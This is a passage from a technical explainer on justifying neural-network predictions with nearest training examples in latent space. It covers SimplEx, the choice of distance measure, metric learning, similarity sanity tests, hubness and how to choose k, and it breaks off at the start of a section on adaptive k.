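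Training examples can also look plausible without being the ones that influenced the output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports this for image generators. Outside encoders that measured only visual similarity ranked plausible training pictures highest, but they did relatively poorly when tested by removing the pictures they selected.

The causal question is much simpler to answer for a classifier that predicts by a vote of neighbours. Using the DeBERTa codes, Su and colleagues searched for training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. They found such a set for every neighbour-vote prediction they tested, with a median of 211 examples removed on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. Two existing search methods for a linear classifier on the same codes succeeded for about 27% of the ToxiGen inputs and under 1% of the e-SNLI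 inputs.

The perfect score follows from the design, because repeatedly deleting neighbours with the winning label eventually changes the vote. The large medians are more informative. They mean that the vote seldom depends on the few examples displayed, since others with the same label can take their place. The codes also stayed fixed, although the deleted examples had helped to train the network. A network trained without them might have computed different codes, which could have led to different neighbours.

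### What do the input and its neighbours share?

The distance between two pictures does not show how they are alike, so one has to compare the pictures themselves. Dong and colleagues looked at the ten neighbours of a cat picture and concluded that the network relied on white fur, round faces and triangular ears. For a blue car, six of the ten neighbours were also blue, so they concluded that colour played a secondary role. These are reasonable guesses, but testing them would require changing the picture, for instance by recolouring the car, and computing its neighbours again.

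Wallace and colleagues ran a test of this kind on text. They deleted one word at a time and measured how much of the neighbours' support disappeared:

importance of word i = conformity of the full text − conformity without word i

They compared this with the usual method, which measures the drop in probability from the network's output layer. In film-review sentences averaging about 20 words, the loss of support singled out 3.65 words on average and the loss of probability 5.79. To see whether the scores reflected context, they put "terribly" before words of praise, as in "terribly impressive", in 66 positive examples. They then ranked the words from the most negative contribution to the most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 by probability, close to the most negative, and 7.9 by support.

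They also examined SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which e-SNLI builds. Its writers left artefacts, which are words that go with a label whatever the first sentence says. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, are common in contradictions. By loss of support, "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. Other artefacts also ranked high:

| Artefact | Label it goes with | Average rank by loss of support | Average rank by loss of probability |
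|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| animal | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| outdoors | entailment | 2.93 | 3.26 |

Wallace and colleagues take the higher ranks as a sign that support better exposes a model's biases. This is fair for the neighbour vote. But if the ordinary output layer makes the decision, the drop in its probability is a more direct measure of what it relies on, and the lower ranks might be correct. The method also misses redundant evidence. When a review praises a film in four ways, deleting one hardly changes the neighbours, so no word seems important. Wallace and colleagues also found no neighbours in either data set that a person could make sense of, so the word scores had to provide the whole explanation.

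SimplEx, the method that Crabbé and colleagues propose, replaces the list of neighbours with a mixture. Given a chosen collection of examples, the corpus, it approximates the input's code by a weighted average of corpus codes:

ĥ = Σ_c w_c h_c, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The weights are chosen to minimise the **residual**, ‖h − ĥ‖, which measures how much of the code the corpus cannot reproduce. Because the head is linear, averaging the corpus examples' scores with the same weights gives the input's scores, with an error at most proportional to the residual. A list of neighbours does not have this relationship to the head's output.

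For the picture at (3, 2), with the six training examples as the corpus, the best mixture is 83% of the dog at (3.5, 2) and 17% of the cat at (1, 3). It lands at (3.07, 2.17), with a residual of 0.19. The head's result there is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the picture, so the mixture also gets the output "dog". The residual slightly exceeds the same-prediction radius of 0.18, so this agreement was not guaranteed. The two nearest cats get no weight, while the third-nearest does because it lies in a direction that helps the reconstruction. A large weight therefore marks an example that helps reconstruct the code, not necessarily one that resembles the input.

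Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on MNIST, with a corpus of 1,000 images, and on prostate cancer patients' records, with a corpus of 100. About five examples were enough to match both codes and outputs closely. Plain averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as the number of neighbours grew. But the same point can have several sets of weights, and so several explanations, for example when one corpus code lies exactly halfway between two others.

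The corpus need not come from the training data, so the weights on its examples cannot be read as causes of the prediction. In one case, a network trained on American patients misclassified a British patient. The prediction looked sound when the corpus was American, because every patient in the mixture had similar features and was correctly classified. When the corpus was British, the network had also misclassified the patient with the largest weight.

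SimplEx also scores individual features. It gradually changes a neutral input, such as a black image, into a corpus example and adds up how far each pixel moves the code towards that of the new input. Crabbé and colleagues tested these scores by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in the corpus images. Blacking out a few of them damaged the reconstruction more than blacking out pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, an established method that scores pixels by their effect on the output. With more pixels, the two methods were equal.

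If the neighbours do decide, one can trace the vote itself back to the features. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, show that a two-class neighbour vote is equivalent to a small network. With k = 3, the winner is the class whose second-nearest example is closer, because that class is the first to collect two votes. The second-nearest dog to (3, 2) is at (5, 2) and the second-nearest cat at (2, 3). Subtracting the squared distance to the dog from the squared distance to the cat gives 2 − 4 = −2, so "cat" wins. Squared Euclidean distances are sums over the coordinates, and the result splits accordingly:

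- x contributes (3 − 2)² − (3 − 5)² = −3, in favour of "cat"
- y contributes (2 − 3)² − (2 − 2)² = 1, in favour of "dog"

This is the simplest setting of their method. The recommended setting spreads the credit over several neighbours and uses a different reference point. To test it, Bley and colleagues removed features in order of their supposed importance and recorded how soon the prediction changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, where lower is better, their method scored 0.189 on a set of chest X-rays, compared with 0.850 for SHAP, a widely used general method. It beat SHAP and a second general method on 9 of 11 data sets, and it takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

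These experiments used features that are meaningful in themselves, such as pixels or the sugar content of wine. In a latent space, x and y are activations, and a user learns nothing from "x favours cat". The calculation would have to continue back through the network's layers to the pixels, and the result would still explain the vote rather than the linear head.

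## Why does the choice of distance change the justification?

The three nearest neighbours of the picture at (3, 2) by Euclidean distance are one dog and two cats, so the vote is "cat". Cosine distance compares only the angles between codes. The three nearest neighbours by angle are the dog at (3.5, 2), 3.9 degrees away, the dog at (6, 3), 7.1 degrees away, and the cat at (3, 3), 11.3 degrees away, so the vote changes to "dog". The dog at (6, 3) is the farthest of the six training examples by Euclidean distance but the second nearest by angle.

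Three other kinds of measure are common. The **dot product**, a · b, equals the two lengths multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle, so it favours long codes. It measures similarity, which means that the highest value counts as nearest. **Mahalanobis distance** divides differences by the spread of the data:

d_M(a, b) = √( (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training codes vary in each direction. A given difference counts for less in a direction where the codes vary widely. One can compute Σ from all the codes together, or from each code's deviation from the mean of its class.

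**Gradient similarity** compares the gradients of the loss on two examples, usually by their dot product or cosine. Two examples are similar if training on either would change the network's weights in much the same direction. Computing a gradient requires a label, so the new input normally gets the label the network predicts.

| Measure | What it keeps | What it discards | Nearest to (3, 2), in order |
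|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | differences in every coordinate | the position of the origin | dog, cat, cat |
| Cosine | angle | length | dog, dog, cat |
| Dot product | angle and length | how far apart the codes are | dog, dog, cat |
| Mahalanobis, all codes | differences relative to overall spread | the scale of each direction | dog, dog, cat |
| Mahalanobis, within classes | differences relative to spread within classes | the scale of each direction | dog, dog, dog |
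| Cosine of gradients (head weights) | angle and labels | length and size of the error | dog, dog, dog |

Label agreement for "dog" can therefore be one third, two thirds or 1. Measures that give the same vote can still select different pictures. The dot product leaves out the dog at (3.5, 2), which is nearest by Euclidean distance, and ranks the dog at (6, 3) first. Most of the measures agree with the linear head here, but this isn't evidence that they are better, because the six codes are invented and six others could have made most of the measures disagree with it.

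### Predictions do not determine a distance

One might hope to settle the matter by looking at how the network uses its codes. Its predictions cannot settle it. Take any invertible matrix D, multiply every latent code by it, and undo the change in the linear head. If W is the matrix whose rows are the class weights w_c, then

(W D⁻¹)(D h) + b = W h + b

Every score stays the same for every input, but the Euclidean distance between two codes a and b changes from ‖a − b‖ to ‖D(a − b)‖, which can reorder the neighbours.

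If D triples the second coordinate in the example, the picture moves to (3, 6) and the head computes x − y/3 − 0.75, which gives the same result as before for every picture. The three nearest training examples are now a dog at distance 0.5, a dog at 2 and a cat at 3, so the Euclidean vote changes to "dog". Many ordinary networks could make this change without extra parts because their activation function, the rectifier, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tripling the weights and constant that feed one activation therefore triples that activation.

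Shifting the origin also changes cosine distances but not Euclidean distances. If we add 10 to the first coordinate of every code and adjust the head's constant to compensate, the three nearest neighbours by angle are all dogs. If we add 10 to the second coordinate instead, they are a cat, a dog and a cat. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the same weakness when cosine is used to match single neurons to concepts. Adding 1 to every activation made the cosine scores nearly useless, although the next layer's constants could have cancelled the change.

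Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the argument on two small trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Cain inserted a matrix and compensated for it in the head, which left all predictions unchanged. Cain then compared the ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change, using the Jaccard overlap (the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in either). The average overlap was 0.72 for both networks. Cain takes this to mean that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 examples, so the share that changed is closer to 16%. With a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the CIFAR-10 images.

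These figures describe which examples appear, not their labels. If one picture of a dog replaces another, the user sees a different example but the vote stays the same. The experiment shows that the displayed examples depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't show how often changing the coordinates also changes label agreement.

The argument also limits a claim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). That paper retrieves similar training examples without claiming that they caused the output. It requires only that the similarity scores reflect the model's actual representation, and describes this as guaranteed "by construction" if the codes also feed into the prediction. The codes do come from the model, but the rule for comparing them usually does not. For example, a head that computes weighted sums never measures the angle between an input and a training example.

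### Does training choose a distance?

Training often includes a penalty on large weights. Tripling one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to a third can leave the predictions unchanged, but it changes the penalty, so the two networks may not be equally likely results of training. The scale of a real network's codes therefore depends partly on the penalty.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in a simpler kind of model. These models recommend items by taking the dot product of two learned lists of numbers, or embeddings, one for the user and one for the item. One common training objective penalises only the product of the two sets of embeddings. Multiplying any coordinate of the user embeddings by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of the item embeddings by it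 therefore leaves the predictions and penalty unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between two items. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one choice of constants gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero.

Another common objective penalises the two sets separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks. It has only one solution apart from rotations, which do not affect cosine. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that solution gives the most meaningful similarities. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, equally good solutions of the first objective gave very different similarities between items. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

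In a reply, Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, blames the training and defends the measure. If all codes have length 1, then

cosine distance = ½ × (Euclidean distance)²

so both distances give the same neighbours in the same order. If the network also has to keep its codes at length 1 during training, it can't freely stretch one coordinate, because the codes would no longer have that length. CLIP, the model of pictures and captions that Feng and colleagues used, trains in this way. Scaling the codes afterwards comes too late, as Bouhsine points out, because any stretching has already changed the angles.

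Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem without new training. Multiplying the codes by D also changes their covariance to DΣDᵀ, and the two changes cancel in the distance formula. Cain suggests the equivalent step of whitening, which rescales the codes so that they vary equally in every direction. But whitening can give unimportant directions too much weight. In Cain's digit network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarges the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the one with the most. If that low-variance direction holds mostly noise, the noise then affects the distance as much as any other direction does.

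Stretching would also not affect a comparison of class scores instead of codes, because the scores stay the same. But this comparison discards any information in the codes that the head ignores. In the example, the nearest neighbour is a dog, the second is a cat, and two dogs and a cat tie for third. A small distance here means that two pictures get similar scores, which a user could see from the scores themselves.

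### Fitting a distance to the labels

Metric learning, an older line of work, chooses the distance from labelled data. It looks for a matrix A and measures Euclidean distance after applying it:

d_A(a, b) = ‖A(a − b)‖

In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (2004), Jacob Goldberger and colleagues let each training example i pick another example j at random, with a probability that falls quickly with distance:

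p_ij = exp(−d_A(hᵢ, hⱼ)²) / Σ exp(−d_A(hᵢ, hₘ)²), summed over all m other than i

"Neighbourhood Components Analysis" learns a matrix A that transforms the data before distances are measured. Each example is randomly assigned a neighbour, with closer examples more likely to be chosen, and the method adjusts A to maximise the expected number of examples whose neighbour shares their label. The assignment probabilities change smoothly with A, so ordinary gradient methods can find improvements, whereas a count of correct votes would change only in jumps.

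Large-margin nearest neighbour, which Kilian Weinberger, John Blitzer and Lawrence Saul proposed in 2005, begins by selecting a few target neighbours with the same label for each training example. The fitting then pulls the targets closer and pushes examples with other labels away. For an example i, a target j and an example l with another label, the penalty is

max( 0, 1 + d_A(hᵢ, hⱼ)² − d_A(hᵢ, hₗ)² )

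It disappears once l's squared distance exceeds the target's by 1. Examples that are already far away have no effect, so the method concentrates on those that would distort a vote.

A fitted distance depends less on the network's arbitrary coordinates, because the best matrix A could undo any earlier stretching of the codes. Large-margin nearest neighbour still depends on them somewhat, because its target neighbours are usually chosen by Euclidean distance. Since fitting aims for high label agreement among the training examples, that agreement is no longer independent evidence, and agreement has to be measured on new inputs. A distance fitted to the true labels also describes the task more than the network. Fitting it to the network's own predictions, including the mistakes, would describe the network.

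### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues compared existing similarity measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They trained logistic regression and neural networks on these data and repeated each experiment ten times, using 500 test inputs each time. They proposed three minimum requirements, two of which are familiar. In the model randomisation test, the rankings from a trained and a randomly initialised network should differ. In the identical class test, the nearest training example should have the predicted label. For the third, the **identical subclass test**, they merged the original classes at random into two new ones and trained the network to distinguish only these. For a correctly classified input, the most similar training example should still come from the same original class.

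The subclass test checks for explanations such as "this cat is an animal because a similar frog was an animal". The label is right, but many users would find the comparison to a frog unconvincing. The scores below are average pass rates.

| Measure | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
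| Euclidean, all layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

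Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which has the best score in both of the last two columns. Its near-perfect score on the identical class test, however, is largely built in. For a classifier with a single layer, they show that

cosine of gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. If the two examples have the same label, cos(r, r′) is never negative. If they have different labels, it often is. With only two classes it is always exactly 1 or −1, so examples with the predicted label come first whenever the angles between inputs are below 90 degrees. The measure returned three dogs for the picture at (3, 2) for this reason. Had the head output "cat", it would have returned three cats.

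In the study by Hanawa and colleagues, logistic regression on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet the cosine of gradients passed the identical class test every time. Label agreement under this measure is therefore almost worthless as support for a prediction. The subclass score is better evidence, because the labels alone do not reveal the original class. When they ranked examples by cos(r, r′) alone, the subclass score was at about chance level.

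The randomisation results also need careful interpretation. For cosine on the last layer, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 for a small network on CIFAR-10, but 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on Segment, a table of measurements from image patches. Hanawa and colleagues still pass cosine, because they fail a measure only if its correlation exceeds about 0.7 in at least one case. On MNIST and Segment, Euclidean distance between raw inputs already passed the identical class test 93% of the time. A random network preserves some of the arrangement of its inputs, so if that arrangement already separates the classes, the rankings can correlate even when the measure does depend on the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) similarly argues that scores for input features can fail such tests even when they depend on the model.

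In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) later applied the two class tests to other methods and added tests of their own. One of the methods ranks training examples by the cosine between gradients of class scores, which differ slightly from gradients of the loss. On MNIST it scored 0.979 for class and 0.975 for subclass, while influence functions scored about 0.1 on both. On CIFAR-10 the exact calculation took more than 90 minutes per image, so they approximated it and got 0.868 and 0.841.

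The order of the methods reversed when some training images were deliberately mislabelled and each method was scored on how early its ranking revealed them. A random ranking scores 0.5. On MNIST, influence functions scored 0.991 and gradient similarity scored 0.030, because it ranked nearly all the mislabelled images at the bottom. Influence functions give large values to examples with high loss, and mislabelled examples usually have high loss. Gradient similarity divides by the length of the gradient, which removes this signal. Someone who wants to find the mislabelled training image behind a wrong prediction therefore needs a different measure from someone who wants a training image that looks like the input.

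Yolcu and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples expose a false cue. They put the same artificial mark on some training images of one class, then marked test images from other classes and kept those that the network wrongly assigned to the marked class. On MNIST, gradient similarity ranked a marked training image first in 97.7% of these cases, compared with 3% for random choice, while influence functions never did. On CIFAR-10, the approximate version did so in half the cases, but there were only 72 cases. Similar examples can evidently reveal what a network relies on, at least when the cue is as simple as a fixed mark.

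Gradient measures also need more memory. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that a gradient has one number for every weight, so storing the gradient for a single training example can take as much memory as the whole network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, even the approximate version needed about 5.5 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 21 megabytes for methods that use only the last layer's codes.

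### The effect of long codes

The dot product failed because a few training examples had very long codes. Suppose the input's code has length 1. A suitable example with a code of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the input has a dot product of 0.9. Another example with a code of length 10 and a cosine of only 0.1 has a dot product of 1.0, so it ranks higher. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and the dot product of gradients repeatedly selected the same few training images for this reason, regardless of the input's class. Replacing the dot product in influence functions with a cosine raised the identical class score for a small network on MNIST from 0.09 to 0.82.

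The dot product on codes sometimes works well, though. Its scores average 0.579 but range from 0.17 on Segment to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, the most accurate CIFAR-10 network in the study. On the two text collections, it did slightly better than cosine. A good result with one network therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Differences in code length can also make Euclidean distance misleading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used the distance to the k-th nearest training code to detect inputs from a different source than the training data. Their measure, FPR95, is the share of such inputs that their method wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. For a network trained on ImageNet photographs, scaling all codes to length 1 lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points.

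The choice of distance matters because ordinary inputs tend to have longer codes than unfamiliar ones. Two codes of length 10 that are 60 degrees apart are 10 units apart. A code of length 2 at 70 degrees from one of them is only 9.5 units from it, so it counts as nearer even though its direction is less similar. After scaling all the codes to length 1, the distances are 1.00 and 1.15, so the code with the more similar direction is nearer. However, scaling discards length, which carries some information about how familiar an input is.

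### Which layer to search

The table of scores also shows that the last layer loses information about subclasses. Last-layer codes do much better than raw inputs on the identical class test but no better on the subclass test, where they average 0.631 under Euclidean distance and raw inputs average 0.644. Training a network only to separate two merged groups does little to keep cats and frogs apart if both belong to the same group. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the nearest example by cosine on the last layer always had the predicted label, but it came from the right original class only 32% of the time. If each merged group holds five original classes, picking at random within the right group would succeed 20% of the time.

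Joining the codes of all layers into one list raised that figure to 71%, because earlier layers keep details that the last one drops. But this list failed the randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST, so it reflects the trained network less. Layers with more or larger activations also dominate the distance when the codes are joined. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours avoids this by searching each layer separately and giving every layer the same number of votes.

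The choice of layer should depend on the purpose. The last layer is the natural choice for describing the head's input. An earlier layer may be better for showing pictures that a person would recognise as similar, although the features that make them similar may not reach the head.

Some networks are trained with extra layers on top, such as the projection head that Sun and colleagues used to compress the code from 2,048 numbers to 128. They got better results with the longer code on all their test sets. A language model computes a list of activations for each token, or piece of a word, so for text one must also choose which tokens to use and how to combine them. Schoenegger and Roth compare the final layer's activations at the last token with their average over all tokens, and treat the two as separate methods.

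### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

A latent code often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces the distances from an input to the data points can become nearly equal, an effect called **distance concentration**. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved that if the variation among these distances becomes negligible compared with their average as dimensions are added, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest approaches 1. The nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than any other data point.

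If each of n coordinates independently follows the same bell curve, the squared distances between random points have a standard deviation of √(2/n) times their mean. That is 100% of the mean in two dimensions and about 2% in 4,096, the length of the code in the 2012 network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. When distances are this similar, a tiny change to the input could replace all of its nearest neighbours.

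Learned codes are not like this, because training pulls examples of a class together and makes many coordinates vary in step. An input that falls inside a tight cluster is much closer to that cluster than to the others, whatever the number of coordinates. The variances along independent directions matter more than the length of the code. For bell-shaped data, the n in the formula becomes

effective n = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

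A code with 4,096 directions, ten with a variance of 1 and the rest with a variance of 0.001, has an effective n of about 20. Whitening prevents arbitrary stretching from changing the neighbours, but it would also raise the effective n to 4,096, which can make the neighbours' distances harder to tell apart.

Distances can concentrate within a cluster, becoming nearly equal, even when the clusters are well separated. The neighbours of a dog picture may then all be dogs, so the label agreement is stable, but the choice of which three dogs to display is close to arbitrary. One can check for this by comparing the distances to the nearest and, say, the hundredth example. If they are nearly equal, the first few pictures are barely closer to the input than the rest of the hundred.

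High dimensions also produce **hubs**, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Miloš Radovanović, Alexandros Nanopoulos and Mirjana Ivanović studied them in *Hubs in Space* (2010). If we list the k nearest neighbours of every point in a data set, each point appears in k lists on average. In two or three dimensions, most points appear in roughly that many. As the number of dimensions grows, some points appear in very many lists and others in none. A point near the centre of the data, or of a cluster, is slightly closer to everything around it. When no point has close neighbours, this small difference is enough to put the central point on many lists.

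Hubness, like concentration, depends more on the effective number of dimensions than on the length of the code. The distance rule also affects which points become hubs. Under Euclidean distance, hubs tend to be central points. In the study by Hanawa and colleagues, the dot product of gradients kept selecting certain images, which were hubs because their gradients were long.

A hub at the centre of its own class may not harm the vote, since its label is usually right, but it provides almost no justification because users would see the same picture beside thousands of different inputs. A mislabelled hub is worse because it adds a wrong vote for each of those inputs. Hubs are easy to find by running a large set of ordinary inputs through the network and counting how often each training example appears among their neighbours. If that count were shown beside a retrieved picture, users could judge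 whether the match is specific to their input.

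## How many neighbours should count?

Even with the distance fixed, the verdict on the picture at (3, 2) depends on how many neighbours vote. Adding the training examples one at a time, in order of Euclidean distance, gives these results:

| k | Neighbour added | Dogs | Cats | Vote | Label agreement for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 1 | 0 | dog | 1.00 |
| 2 | cat | 1 | 1 | tie | 0.50 |
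| 3 | cat | 1 | 2 | cat | 0.33 |
| 4 | dog | 2 | 2 | tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | cat | 2 | 3 | cat | 0.40 |
| 6 | dog | 3 | 3 | tie | 0.50 |

At k = 6 every training example votes, so any picture, even one of a bicycle, gets three votes for each class. An odd k prevents ties between two classes, but three classes can still tie with one vote each at k = 3.

### Noise and detail

With k = 1, a single wrong label can decide the vote. Suppose there are two classes, annotators mislabelled 10% of the training examples at random, and all the nearby examples really belong to the input's class. The vote is then wrong in 10% of cases with one neighbour, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five. Adding neighbours helps only while they come from the right class. As k grows, the vote eventually includes examples from other classes, and small groups of unusual examples are outvoted by the examples around them.

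Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, tested the effect of noise by changing MNIST labels at random. A small k was best with clean labels but did very poorly when noise was high, and the best k rose with the noise level.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (Touza, Guidedi and Kolyang, 2026) combined both difficulties in one artificial data set. Half of it was a fine checkerboard of two classes with correct labels. The other half had a single straight boundary and some flipped labels. The best single k averaged 4.4 with no flipped labels and 18.6 when 30% were flipped. The larger value suits the noisy half but blurs the checkerboard.

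People usually choose k by testing several values on held-out examples. With latent codes, these examples should also be excluded from the network's training data. Training pulls together the codes of examples with the same label, even when that label is wrong, so testing on the training codes can make a small k look better than it will be on new inputs.

### What the classical theory promises

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the best-known result about a single neighbour in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967). Let R\* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the same codes. For two classes, as the number of training examples grows without limit, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches a value R that satisfies

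R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

The error is therefore at most twice the best possible. For example, suppose that 90% of the pictures with a certain code show dogs and the rest show cats. The best classifier always answers "dog" and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour has practically the same code, so it also has a 90% chance of showing a dog. The nearest-neighbour prediction is wrong when one picture shows a dog and the other a cat, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Cover and Hart assumed some regularity in the data, but Devroye (1981) proved the bound without this assumption in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

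Using more neighbours can close the gap completely. Results in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) imply that the error of the vote approaches R\* if k grows without limit while k/n, the share of the n training examples that vote, shrinks to zero. Increasing k averages out the randomness in individual labels, and shrinking the share keeps the neighbours close to the input. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million.

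These theorems describe a limit, so they don't show whether 50,000 examples are enough or which k to use with them. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2020) warn that the nearest neighbour may be very far away when data are limited, particularly in many dimensions. Results for finite data usually assume that the label probabilities change smoothly across the space, but Balsubramani and colleagues point out that nobody can check this from a sample.

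Latent codes raise two further problems. If a network gives some dogs and cats the same code, R\* includes the resulting errors, and no choice of k can remove them. The theory also assumes that the stored examples and the new input are independent draws from one source. The stored codes violate this assumption because the network that computes them was trained on the same examples and labels.

### Rare classes

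A class cannot receive more votes than it has training examples. If it has 30 and k is 75, at least 45 of the neighbours at any layer must have other labels, so its label agreement there cannot exceed 30/75 = 40%, however typical the input. The rare class always loses the vote if there is only one other class, and it can win against several only when they split the remaining votes.

In Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, this shortfall adds up over the layers. With four layers, an input from the rare class has a nonconformity of at least 180 out of 300 for its true label. If only 15 of 750 calibration examples score that high, the p-value of the true label is at most 0.02, so an ordinary member of the class looks very unusual. Class-wise calibration corrects this by comparing the input only with calibration examples from the rare class, which have the same limit on same-class neighbours. But a class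 with 30 training examples may have very few calibration examples. With three, the corrected p-value can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Even a small k can be too large for a rare class. In Ecoli, one of the data sets that Touza and colleagues used, the largest class is 71.5 times the size of the smallest, which has two examples. With k = 5, label agreement for that smallest class cannot exceed 40%. Full agreement is possible only if k is no larger than the class, and k should be much smaller. With k = 30, a class of 30 gets full agreement only if all its members are closer to the input than any example from another class.

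Another solution is to search each class separately for the same number of neighbours, then use their distances to determine which label fits best.

### Why k depends on the number of stored examples

Researchers use values of k from 10 to 1,000. For ImageNet, the table is based on the 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Use | Stored examples | k | k as a share of all examples | k as a share of an average class |
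|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at one layer, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, MNIST | 60,000 | 75 per layer | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.10% | 1% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.40% | 40% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour, ImageNet | 1,200,000 | 1,000 | 0.08% | 83% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour, 1% of ImageNet | 12,000 | 10 | 0.08% | 83% |

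The last four rows come from Sun and colleagues, whose method for detecting unfamiliar inputs uses no labels. They chose each k from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. A k that works well for detection may be too large for a vote. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so 200 neighbours are equivalent to 40% of a class.

The two ImageNet rows show why k has to change with the number of stored examples. If we keep a random 1% of the photographs, about 10 of an input's 1,000 nearest neighbours remain, so the tenth neighbour in the sample is about as far away as the thousandth was in the full set. With k still at 1,000, we would reach about as far as the 100,000th neighbour in the full set, which is more than 80 classes' worth of photographs. When Sun and colleagues varied k, detection worked best with k = 1,000 on all the data and k = 10 on 1% of it.

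Scaling k in this way keeps the neighbourhood the same size, but the vote becomes more precise as k grows. If 70% of the examples around an input are dogs, the share of dogs in a random sample of them typically differs from 70% by about 14 percentage points for a sample of 10 and about 1.4 for a sample of 1,000. "We used 50 neighbours" therefore means little without the number of stored examples and the class sizes.

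### Neighbours counted and neighbours shown

When 75 neighbours vote and a person sees only the nearest three, those three can easily favour a different label. If 45 of the 75 are dogs and their labels are unrelated to their distance, at least two of the nearest three will be from other classes in about 35% of cases.

Papernot and McDaniel show ten neighbours, taken from the last hidden layer of an ImageNet network, for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The network labels the photograph "basketball". The neighbours show basketball players, with a ball that looks similar and is often in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players. They conclude that the ball contributed to the first prediction.

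The neighbours help suggest this idea, and the cropping supports it. However, Papernot and McDaniel took the neighbours only from the class the network predicted, so all ten would have had the matching label even if most of the nearest photographs overall had shown something else. A caption such as "3 of 75 neighbours shown; 45 of the 75 are dogs" would reveal such disagreement.

One can also count only as many neighbours as a person can inspect. Dong and colleagues tested a vote at each layer of ResNet18 in which each of the k nearest training examples has a weight of 1/k and the rest have none. With k = 10, only ten pictures count. At suitable layers, this did not reduce accuracy compared with the original network, and k mattered much less than the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues recommend k = 10 for CIFAR-10 as the best balance between accuracy and a short explanation.

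This is good evidence that a vote does not need 75 examples. But the three data sets have classes of equal size and fairly clean labels, which favour a small k. Changing k can also correct some predictions and spoil others while accuracy stays about the same.

### Letting k vary from input to input

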